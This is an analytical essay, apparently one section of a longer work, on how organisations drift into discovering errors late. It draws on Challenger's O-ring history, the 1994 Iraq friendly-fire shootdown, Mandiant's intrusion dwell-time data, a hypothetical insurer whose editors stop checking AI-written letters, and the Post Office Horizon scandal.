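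### Dormant errors and lengthening dormancy

Reason and Turner give good grounds for thinking that errors often lie dormant before accidents, but they don't show that errors lie dormant for longer as an accident approaches, which the latency argument requires. Perneger describes the holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model as opening and closing at random, which would not produce a trend. Safeguard's *pure reason*, a magazine article about Reason's work, points out that he once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the layers, but that the model remained a static picture that explained little about gradual loss of control.

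Turner's incubation period comes closer to describing lengthening latency, because contradictory events accumulate during it. But undetected errors can accumulate even when they take no longer to detect.

Accident records can also make dormancy look worse than it is. Suppose that half of a plant's errors always last one week and the other half always last nine. An emergency at a random moment is nine times as likely to coincide with a nine-week error as with a one-week error. Investigators would therefore keep finding long-standing errors even though the plant's average latency had not changed. Inquiries also mostly follow disasters, so they can't show how many organisations had just as many dormant errors but avoided disaster by luck. Evidence that latency is rising has to come from dated records of ordinary errors, including those that never caused an accident.

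## How do organisations come to treat late discovery as normal?

The space shuttle's booster rockets left a dated record of damage, which most accidents lack. After each launch the two boosters fell into the sea, and NASA recovered them to reuse their steel cases. Engineers then took the joints apart and looked for damage, even after flawless flights. They repeatedly found damage that the design should have prevented, but NASA continued to launch. On 28 January 1986 a joint in the right-hand booster failed during the launch of Challenger, and all seven crew members died.

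The sociologist Diane Vaughan's theory, built on this record, is the best-known explanation of how people get used to signs of danger. Others explained similar histories differently. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen stressed the pressures of cost and workload, and the US Army officer Scott Snook stressed the gap between written rules and daily practice.

### O-ring damage, flight by flight

Each booster consisted of steel segments joined end to end. Two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the hot gas inside, with the secondary ring as a backup to the primary, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

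The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown. Engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a real firing. The two halves of the joint bent away from each other instead of together, which loosened their grip on the rings. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, one warning of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either. NASA adopted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

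| Flight | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review and gave it no tracking number |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Accepted the risk of more, because they calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
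| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot behind primary rings and the first trace of heat on a secondary ring, after the coldest launch so far | Accepted the risk, and gave headquarters a one-page summary that left out temperature |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches that had never sealed, and erosion of the secondary ring behind it | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

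The limit on acceptable damage rose as the damage grew, from zero to 0.090 inches after flight 41-B. That left a margin of about 5% before the point at which the laboratory had stopped testing. The primary ring from 51-B then lost nearly twice as much as the calculated worst case. Managers decided that the calculation still held for any primary ring that had sealed, and that this one had never sealed because the leak check before launch had used too little pressure to expose the fault. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the calculation had failed for the booster's nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the field joints between segments. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, answered that the field joints already had a stronger leak check.

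However, the stronger leak check also caused damage. The test air blew holes in the putty, and on the next firing those holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. On the first nine flights, with low test pressure, engineers found one damaged ring in a field joint. After NASA raised the pressure, more than half of the flights had damage in those joints. For the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88% as the pressure went up in two steps. Thiokol and NASA knew the check could do this, and accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

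A launch constraint was meant to stay in place until someone had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy treated it as a requirement to present the latest data at each flight's review, and it was waived six times in a row. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why he had recommended closing them, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problems closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called that entry an error.

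NASA found the physical signs quickly. It opened the damaged joint from 51-B after 57 days, and a week after 51-C flew, Mulloy asked for a history of all the O-ring damage. But more than eight years passed between the 1977 test and the accident. Almost all the delay therefore came between the first sign and recognition of the problem, and better inspection would have done little to shorten it.

How long recognition took depends on whose recognition counts. Ray understood the flaw within weeks, but he had no authority to change the design. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that the seal was a critical problem, that Thiokol should speed up work on it and that it was safe to keep flying. They recognised a weakness in the joint but did not see it as a reason to stop, which was the judgment that mattered on 28 January. Their response could still reasonably be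 called recognition followed by slow correction. The officials who decided to launch also did not know the recent history of the O-rings.

### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a cycle NASA repeated. A sign of possible danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time, people compared the new damage with what they had accepted the time before, so the standard could move a long way without anyone deciding to move it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and told Times Higher Education that behaviour that outsiders see as deviant can come to seem normal inside an organisation.

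Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, described the same pattern as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard a little. Safe returns were weak evidence of safety, because even if every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, NASA would have had about a 38% chance of completing the 24 safe flights that preceded Challenger's last.

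Vaughan disagrees with one part of Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette. Players know the gun is loaded, but she concluded that the managers did not think they were gambling with lives. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that nobody broke any rules and that the disaster came from conformity. The claim about rules seems too strong, since NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management and the Commission found that it hadn't. Her conclusion about motives is more plausible, because people who are knowingly hiding a fatal risk don't usually describe it in an 18-page briefing, as Marshall did after 51-C.

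She also argued that the engineers' and managers' shared beliefs would not have lasted without two supports. One was what she called the culture of production, in which everyone took schedules and tight budgets for granted. The other was structural secrecy, the way large organisations lose information without anyone hiding it. Marshall's 18 pages on 51-C, for example, had been cut to one chart by the time they reached headquarters.

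### Rasmussen's boundaries

Vaughan's theory depends on a group of people seeing and discussing the warnings. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how safety can decline even if nobody sees a warning. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff can't cope with the workload beyond the second, and an accident may happen beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance.

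People try small variations in how they work within the boundaries of bankruptcy, overload and safe performance. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers reward the cheaper variations and staff prefer the easier ones, which pushes the work away from bankruptcy and overload and towards the boundary of safe performance. Safety campaigns counter this pressure only while they are running.

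Extra safeguards can make this worse. When a system has several, skipping one "has no immediate, visible effect", as Rasmussen put it, and people come to think it doesn't matter. The risk one person takes then depends on which safeguards other people have skipped, perhaps in another department. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Those responsible for cargo, passengers, timetables and harbour design had each made sensible savings, and nobody could see how the savings combined.

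In Reason's terms, latent conditions can accumulate this way in several layers at once. It also explains why errors might take longer to detect as safeguards weaken, which neither the Swiss cheese model nor Turner's incubation period does. Rasmussen inferred the movement from accident reports, including those on Bhopal and Chernobyl, and his paper contains no measurements of it.

### From written rules to local practice over Iraq

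On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an AWACS, a radar aircraft with air traffic controllers on board, was supervising both flights. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook attributed the accident to what he called practical drift, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

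In Snook's account, planners write strict rules for the worst case, in which everyone's actions depend closely on everyone else's. On ordinary days the units hardly affect each other, so the rules seem excessive, and each unit settles into a practice that suits its own work. When the units eventually do depend on each other, each follows its own practice while assuming that the others are following the rules.

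Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident* gives enough detail to compare the no-fly zone rules with what the helicopters did.

- **Entry.** Fighters were to sweep the zone before any allied aircraft went in. The helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside it, that they had an official exemption, but nobody told the fighter pilots.
- **Radio.** Aircraft in the zone were to use a separate frequency. The helicopters stayed on the one for the journey there, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios.
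- **Identification.** Aircraft were to switch to a code that marked them as friendly inside the zone. The helicopter pilots did not know that a separate code existed.
- **Control.** One AWACS controller handled aircraft on the way to the zone and another took over inside it. The first controller normally kept the helicopters, since they rarely went far in.

On 14 April the helicopters went on from Zakhu towards Irbil, deep inside the zone. The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters entered it. Their lead pilot saw two slow aircraft on radar, tried the code for the zone and got no valid reply. He then flew past, mistook the Black Hawks for Russian-built helicopters of the kind Iraq used, and fired without waiting for the permission the rules required.

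Snook's theory fits the last stage very well, because the F-15 pilots believed no friendly helicopters were in the zone. It fits the earlier stages less well. The exemption from the sweep was official, and staff had briefed the commander on the use of the other frequency as a safety measure. The pilots had never heard of the code, so they could hardly have drifted from it. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had written a procedure for handling helicopters inside the zone. They think the controllers' habit "probably" developed because it was efficient, but they had no dated record of it. The shootdown therefore shows a wide gap between rules and practice, but not that the gap grew steadily.

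There had been signs in Iraq too. Helicopter pilots testified that six months earlier they had complained about fighters locking their radar onto them and had asked for radios that could reach the fighters, which they got after the accident. A week before the shootdown, the fighter group held a safety meeting because of close calls caused by poor flight discipline. These signs were scattered among units that did not know each other's habits, and nobody saw enough of them to need an explanation, whereas at NASA the same people had received one sign after another and explained each one away.

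The commander thought he did know. He flew on the helicopters and believed that the AWACS was watching them closely. He also flew F-16s, whose pilots received the helicopters' schedules, and he assumed that every squadron received them. But the leader of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, and the F-15 squadron had not. The good practice that the commander saw for himself therefore helped to hide the problem elsewhere.

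More senior officials shared this untested confidence. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall, who wrote in 1993 that flying missions in support of UN peacekeeping needed no special training and that briefings before each mission were sufficient.

### Skipped checks on AI output

Suppose an insurer uses AI to write letters to customers, and its policy requires an editor to compare every letter with the customer's file. In a busy week the editor approves 50 letters without opening the files. Nobody complains, so she does it again the next time she is busy. After a few months she opens a file only when a letter looks odd, and newer colleagues learn the job by watching her.

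A month without complaints is some evidence that the letters are good, so she isn't being irrational, but the evidence may be very weak. The table shows the chance that 50 unchecked letters cause no visible harm in their first month, for an AI system that gets 2% of letters wrong and for one that gets 20% wrong. It uses the harm rate from the two-rate model.

| Harm rate per undetected error | 2% of letters wrong | 20% of letters wrong |
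|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a month | 91% | 38% |
| 0.01 a month | 99% | 91% |

At the higher harm rate, a quiet month is 2.4 times as likely with the good system as with the bad one, so it gives the editor some evidence about which system she has. At the lower rate it is only 1.1 times as likely, so it gives her almost none. If she had read the 50 letters against the files, she would have expected to find one error with the good system and ten with the bad one. Skipping checks without incident is therefore least informative about the errors that take longest to surface. It feels equally reassuring at either harm rate, which may be how long latency sustains itself.

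The three theories suggest different things to look for in such an office. Vaughan's raises the question of whether the editors compare a bad letter with the original policy or with last month's bad letters. If they now say that the system "always gets a few dates wrong", they have come to treat the errors as normal, as NASA did after 41-B. Rasmussen's draws attention to deadlines and the other safeguards. An editor who knows that a second program scans every letter has a reason to read less carefully, and the program's designers may have assumed that she wouldn't. Snook's concerns the people further along, such as a claims handler who relies on a letter because the policy requires someone to check it.

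The 2026 research on reviewers fits parts of this. The output target at the firm in He and colleagues' study is a clear example of Rasmussen's pressure towards efficiency. Bollinger and colleagues' point that operators become less critical as agents prove useful is closest to the editor's story.

None of this research shows that one harmless skip leads to the next. Human reviewers at the firm He and colleagues studied may have approved more code without comment because they were overloaded, or because automated reviewers had already made the useful comments. Logs of individual reviewers could distinguish these explanations. If reviewers were learning from skips that caused no trouble, their reading time should fall after a run of uneventful approvals and jump back up after an error is found. If they were tired, it should recover after a rest, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

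### Is drift visible only afterwards?

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments in the 1970s. It is an obvious worry about all three theories, because an investigator who knows that a joint failed will read old memos about the joint as warnings.

This objection is weaker for Challenger than for most cases, because the warnings are dated. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote on 31 July 1985 that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had on 51-B, the result would be "loss of human life". But the Commission's history follows one part of a very complicated machine. One NASA official testified that people in the program had considered the boosters among the "least worrisome" things in it. Without knowing how many equally alarming memos engineers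 wrote about parts that never failed, it is hard to say how much this one should have stood out.

NASA made a similar mistake the night before the Challenger launch. When managers and engineers discussed the cold, they compared the temperatures of flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at anything from 53°F to 75°F. They left out the flights without damage. By the Commission's count, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The forecast for Challenger was far colder than any of these, and its joints were at 31°F when it launched. Researchers who study drift only in organisations that had accidents make the same kind of mistake, because rules may slip just as far in organisations that never have one.

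Departing from procedure often does good. Rasmussen pointed out that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants who want to stop work can do so by obeying every rule. He found that operators' violations were often quite rational given their workload. He also warned that after an accident it is always easy to find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice. The F-16 squadron leader who obtained the helicopter schedules also departed from normal procedure, and if the F-15 squadron had done the same, the 26 people might have lived.

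The safety researcher Sidney Dekker accepts much of this. In *Drift into Failure* (2011) he argues that organisations approach disaster through small steps that each made sense to the people who took them, and that past success makes each new step look safe. In reply to the hindsight objection, he says investigators should reconstruct what people knew and wanted at the time, and explain why their actions seemed reasonable. This is good advice for avoiding unfair blame, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing comparison, since small reasonable steps also lead to most improvements.

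A more useful proposal of Dekker's, from a chapter of *Resilience Engineering* (2006), is to look at the gap between how managers imagine the work and how people actually do it. An outsider could measure that gap before anything goes wrong. In the insurer's office, it would be the difference between the share of letters managers believe the editors check and the share for which somebody opened the file. A large gap wouldn't prove that the letters were bad, but it would mean that managers had no sound reason to think they were good.

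The best evidence that adaptation can be safe comes from research on high reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. From the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. On carriers they found that authority shifted during busy periods from the most senior people to those who knew most about the problem, and that even very junior sailors could halt landings if they saw a danger. The organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe retell the story of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land and searched the deck. The next day his commander praised him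 in a formal ceremony.

These studies have the opposite selection problem, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the equally impressive record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of close calls behind it. However, the Berkeley research shows that an organisation can follow formal rank and procedure loosely and still be very safe, so a departure from written rules isn't enough to diagnose decline.

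People on the carrier learn about their mistakes much sooner than people in the insurer's office. A bad landing is obvious in seconds and the crew reviews it the same day, so they soon find out whether a change in how they work was safe. This fits Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary of safe performance visible and let people practise near it, which he thought might be safer than demanding large margins that erode under pressure. The editor who stops opening files gets no such quick feedback. If a letter wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers floods, she may be the first person able to notice the error, and only after a flood.

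## What does it show when victims find errors before reviewers do?

An auditor and a customer whose house has flooded could find the same mistake in an insurer's letter on the same day, so detection latency alone doesn't show whether the insurer's checks worked. The insurer also needs to record how each error was found.

In the two-rate model, latency depends only on the sum of the review rate and the harm rate. It can therefore hide changes in the individual rates, as these variations on one starting point show.

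| What changes | Review rate | Harm rate | Mean latency | Share discovered through harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 months | 50% |
| Review weakens | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6.7 months | 67% |
| Harm surfaces sooner | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.5 months | 75% |
| Both rates halve | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 months | 50% |
| Review weakens while harm surfaces sooner | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 months | 75% |

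When review alone weakens, latency and the harm share both rise, as the latency argument predicts. If only latency rises, checkers and victims have both become slower to notice errors, perhaps because AI now phrases its mistakes more convincingly. If only the harm share rises, checkers have become worse, but victims' quicker complaints have kept latency from rising. A company that tracked latency alone would miss this last change, even though its reviewers had become half as effective.

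### Fifteen years of computer intrusions

Computer security is one of the few fields with a long public record of both measures. Mandiant, a security firm now part of Google Cloud, investigates break-ins for clients and publishes the median "dwell time", the number of days an attacker was inside a network before anyone detected the intrusion. This is close to detection latency, with the break-in as the error. Mandiant also publishes the share of intrusions that victims found with their own staff or tools and the share they learned of from someone else, including the attacker. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), its newest report, covers 2011 to 2025.

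| Year | Median days undetected | Found internally | Found through outsiders | Median days, internal | Median days, outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% | 94% | – | – |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% | 69% | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% | 53% | 56 | 320 |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% | 38% | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% | 53% | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% | 41% | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% | 47% | 18 | 28 |
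| 2022 | 16 | 37% | 63% | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% | 54% | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% | 57% | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% | 48% | 9 | 25 |

Mandiant sells security services and reports only its own cases. Its clients are organisations that discovered a break-in and could pay for an investigation, so the series leaves out intrusions that nobody has found and those that victims handled alone. The start of an intrusion can also be uncertain. Mandiant's Jurgen Kutscher notes in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that attackers using one hidden program stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. Still, the figures come from investigations of real incidents, so they are better evidence than a survey of security managers.

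From 2011 to 2017 the two measures mostly improved together. The median fell from 416 days to 101, and the share found internally rose from 6% to 62%, as the model predicts when review gets stronger. An early edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* suggests why victims found so few intrusions themselves in 2011. Only 54% of compromised machines contained malicious software, and the attackers used valid login details in every case. A security team that searched only for malicious software could not have found the other 46%, however often it searched.

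Between 2020 and 2022 the median fell from 24 days to 16, an apparent improvement, but the share found internally also fell, from 59% to 37%. The model allows a rough estimate of what happened. If the two rates are constant, the chance per day that somebody finds an intrusion is about 0.69 divided by the median, and each route's part of that chance is proportional to its share of discoveries. By this estimate, victims' own staff found about 1.7% of the remaining intrusions a day in 2020 and 1.6% in 2022, while outsiders went from 1.2% to 2.7%. Intrusions became shorter because outsiders revealed them faster, while internal detection hardly changed.

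The newest figures show the reverse. In 2025 the median rose from 11 days to 14, and the share found internally rose from 43% to 52%. Kutscher reads the higher share as a sign that organisations are improving their internal visibility. But by the same calculation, the internal rate barely changed, from 2.7% a day in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, while the outsiders' rate fell from 3.6% to 2.4%. On this reading, the internal share rose mostly because outsiders' detection slowed.

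These rates are rough because the model assumes that all intrusions are alike. If they were, each would have the same daily chance of being found internally and the same daily chance of being found by outsiders, so the median time to detection would be the same for both groups. In 2017 the median was 57.5 days for intrusions found internally and 186 days for those found by outsiders. Some intrusions are evidently much harder to notice than others, and these tend to last until an outsider finds them. A change in the mix of intrusions can therefore shift both measures even if nobody's skill at detection has changed.

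The jump in the outsiders' median from 11 days to 25 probably comes from a change in what Mandiant counted. The 2024 figure combined attackers with other outsiders. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives a median of 26 days for other outsiders alone in 2024. Their median in 2025 was also 26.

### Attackers who announce themselves

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Most attackers try to stay hidden, but ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to get paid. Their ransom note ends the dwell time, so they decide how long the measured latency is.

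Suppose, for example, that one year's five break-ins last 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 days, a median of 50. The next year has five break-ins of the same lengths, plus four ransomware attacks that the attackers reveal after five days each. The median falls to 10 days, even though defenders are no better at finding break-ins and have suffered four more attacks.

SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* reported that ransomware rose from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2019 to 25% in 2020, while the median detection time fell from 56 days to 24. The median was 5 days for ransomware cases and 45 for the rest. In the Americas, where more than 27% of incidents involved ransomware, the median fell from 60 days to 17. In the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware declined, the median rose from 54 days to 76. Mandiant said that ransomware had undoubtedly driven the median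 down.

Ransomware doesn't explain the whole improvement, however. Even without it, the 2020 median was 45 days, down from 56 days for all cases in 2019, some of which were ransomware. In 2025 the ransomware attacks that staff discovered themselves had a median of 12 days, longer than the 9 days for all internal discoveries, so ransomware can't be what keeps the internal median low. Intrusions that lasted more than six months also fell, from 32% of all cases in 2018 to about 13% of the cases without ransomware in 2025. Defenders seem to have become better at finding intruders over the long run, though by less than the headline median suggests.

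A decline in ransomware can also make the measure look worse. Ransomware fell from 21% of Mandiant's investigations in 2024 to 13% in 2025, which by itself would tend to lengthen the median. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to two other groups, spies and North Korean IT workers who get jobs under false identities. Both had a median of 122 days. The IT workers mostly did the jobs they were paid to do, so there was little visible harm to expose them.

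A breach with a short dwell time can still do a lot of damage. Criminals can encrypt a company's files within days, while a spy may stay in a network for months and copy only a few documents. SecurityWeek, writing about the 2021 figures, concluded that dwell time did not consistently correlate with the effect of a breach.

Other work should separate errors that are quickly noticed from errors that aren't. If the care-home company's payroll software had stopped paying night workers altogether, the company would have known on 28 March. If a company's errors became more obvious, its latency would fall and its harm share would rise, as when harm surfaces sooner in the model, but its latency for less obvious errors could be getting longer at the same time.

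### Why harm is a poor detector

Unlike victims who receive a ransom note, most people harmed by someone else's error are not told what happened or who caused it.

Victims may not know enough to trace the cause. Mandiant found criminals using stolen customer records to make later scam calls more convincing. Someone who loses money to such a call can't easily know that a company leaked her details, or which one. Similarly, an AI-written letter from the insurer might wrongly tell a customer that her policy excludes storm damage, so she pays for a new roof and never claims. If she is the only person who got that mistake, no one will discover the error through her loss, but if a thousand people got it, one of them may eventually show the letter to a lawyer, and the error will be found late.

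Other victims know exactly what is wrong but lack the standing to be believed. The care-home company's help desk checked the night worker's correct report against the faulty rule and dismissed it. Subpostmasters in Britain who said that the Post Office's accounting system was showing false shortfalls were also disbelieved, with far more damaging consequences. An organisation is likely to trust its software over an individual, particularly one who would gain if the software were wrong. Each dismissal also makes the next complaint easier to dismiss, since staff can say that they have looked into the problem before.

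People may also have nowhere to report errors. A help desk for account holders doesn't help a stranger whose medical file the company has published. Someone rejected for a job by an automated system may find that the rejection came from an address that accepts no replies. Christiano's example of law enforcement that suppresses complaints goes further, because the organisation itself blocks the reports and its figures improve as a result.

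The chances of getting past each of these obstacles multiply. Suppose nobody reviews the work and an undetected error hurts an average of 0.4 people a month. If every injured person got through to someone who could act, mean latency would be 2.5 months. If only half of them can trace the cause, half of those find somewhere to report it, and half of those are believed, the rate at which harm reveals the error drops to 0.05 a month and mean latency rises to 20 months. This assumes that each new victim has an independent chance of getting through. If the same obstacle stops every victim, for example because the letters never mention the cover they wrongly deny, the rate is zero and the error is never found.

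The obstacles also distort the harm share. Suppose the same company does a little checking, at a review rate of 0.05 a month. If it registers every complaint, its latency is 2.2 months and its harm share is 89%. If seven out of eight complaints fail to register, its latency rises to 10 months but its harm share falls to 50%. Judged by harm share, the company looks better when it misses complaints, so someone should check that victims can still get through.

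Whenever a company recognises an error, it can search its old complaints for the first person who reported the error correctly and record how long that report went unheeded. In the payroll case, 77 days passed between the night worker's report and the manager's discovery. The search would find complaints that staff dismissed, but it would miss the customer who paid for her own roof.

### Outsiders invited to look

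Some organisations want outsiders to find their errors. Software companies pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws, open-source projects publish their code so that anyone can inspect it, and researchers post drafts for strangers to criticise. An organisation that does this might learn of most of its errors from outside because it takes checking seriously. If the harm share counted every outsider as a victim, it would make careful organisations look negligent.

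The remedy is to count invited checkers as part of review. A bounty hunter who finds a hole in a login page is doing the same job as a tester on the company's payroll, so her discoveries should raise the review rate. They count even if criminals had already used the hole unnoticed, because she was looking for flaws. The route records how somebody found an error, so the company has to work out separately what harm the error had done by then.

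Mandiant's categories do not quite separate discovery through review from discovery through harm. Of the organisations it investigated in 2025, 14% learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom note, which clearly counts as harm. Another 34% heard from outsiders such as police forces, security companies and industry partners. Many of these outsiders had probably not been harmed by the intrusion, but the victim had not necessarily asked them to look for it. An investigator might find one company's files while examining a server that criminals had used against another. Such warnings are valuable, but a company would be unwise to rely on them. They belong in a separate category between review and harm. The harm share for 2025 could have been anywhere from 14% to 48%, assuming that no internal discoveries began with damage.

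Inviting victims to look for errors doesn't always make them checkers. If the care-home company had asked its night workers to read their payslips and report mistakes, the worker who wrote in April could still have found the error only after it had cost her £60. The same is true of customers who try an unfinished product released as a "test version", unless they know the risk and can avoid it. An outsider belongs in the review rate if she can look for errors before she bears the loss.

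Outside checkers also see only what an organisation shows them. A bounty hunter can probe the insurer's website, but she can't compare its letters with its customers' files, which are rightly private. If a company cut its own reviewers and pointed to its bounty programme as a replacement, it would lose its review rate for nearly everything except public software. The overall figures might barely change if most of its recorded errors were in that software.

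## What does the Post Office Horizon scandal show?

For about twenty years, Britain's Post Office treated errors in its accounting software, Horizon, as theft or carelessness by the people who ran its branches. Horizon contained no AI, but the case is a better test of the latency argument than most scandals because there are fault reports with known dates and a High Court judgment on the software itself.

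Self-employed subpostmasters run most of Britain's post offices. They kept their accounts mainly on paper until late 1999, when the Post Office began to install Horizon. According to the High Court judge Peter Fraser (2019) in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, Horizon recorded every sale, benefit payment and delivery of cash. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, it calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. The branch had a shortfall if the count was lower than Horizon had calculated.

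ICL, a British computer company partly owned by the Japanese company Fujitsu, designed and ran Horizon. Fujitsu later absorbed ICL. In 2010 the Post Office replaced the first version, now known as Legacy Horizon, with Horizon Online.

Under the standard contract, subpostmasters were liable for any loss caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any loss caused by their assistants. The Post Office treated almost every shortfall as such a loss. Subpostmasters who disagreed had to show what had gone wrong, although Fujitsu held most of the records that might have shown it. In an earlier judgment on the contracts, in March 2019, Fraser ruled that the Post Office had to prove that a subpostmaster had caused a loss.

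People who could not pay lost their branches and often their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could open the next morning, and were then charged with false accounting. In England and Wales, the Post Office usually investigated and prosecuted these cases itself. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, and more than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

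More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office as a group. In December 2019 it agreed to pay them £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. Days later Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in both versions of Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times, and he compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat.

### Convictions, compensation and the inquiry

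The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because of "egregious" failures of investigation and disclosure, according to *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases* by the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts. The court upheld three others, in which it did not consider Horizon's figures essential to the prosecution. Parliament then quashed most of the remaining convictions in bulk, through an Act that took effect on 24 May 2024.

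Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026) gives the latest figures that ministers have reported to Parliament. The Act quashed at least one conviction for 611 people, and officials had told 574 of them by 24 October 2025. Officials checked another 390 people's cases and found that they did not qualify. A separate Act covers Scotland, where it had quashed 64 convictions by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) lists 944 records of possible Horizon convictions in England and Wales, 40 of which had too little information for officials to trace the case.

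The Horizon compensation schemes have paid roughly fourteen claimants for every person whom prosecutors charged. By 30 September 2026 they had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Of the £1,666 million paid by 31 July, £1,026 million came from the Horizon Shortfall Scheme, which is mainly for people without convictions who had paid or suffered from false shortfalls (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026).

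A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published its first volume, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that at least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide. Williams also found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs and that people at the Post Office should have known.

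In July 2026 Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said that he would publish Volumes 2 to 6 together and was still some months from finishing. They had not appeared by the end of November, and UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which summarises a BBC report, gives early 2027 as the expected date. These volumes will tell the story in order from Horizon's beginnings, so they may change some of the dates on which particular people are known to have recognised a fault.

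### What a cash count can detect

Bookkeepers have long had a method for shortening detection latency. In Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), the Post Office's computing expert, Robert Worden, explains that accounts represent something outside them, such as the money in a till, and that somebody has to compare the two from time to time. Counting everything is slow, so traders used to do it rarely. By the time they found a discrepancy, several mistakes might have caused it, and they had no indication of where any of them had happened.

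Double-entry bookkeeping helped people find errors sooner. If a farmer buys a sheep for five shillings, he adds five shillings to the value of his sheep and subtracts five shillings from his money, so the total stays the same. If he forgets one of the entries, the total changes, and he can find the mistake that evening without counting the flock.

Double-entry bookkeeping can't catch every error. Suppose software records one £8,000 cash delivery four times, with matching debits and credits each time. The books still balance, so only counting the cash will reveal that the branch has £24,000 less than the software's records show.

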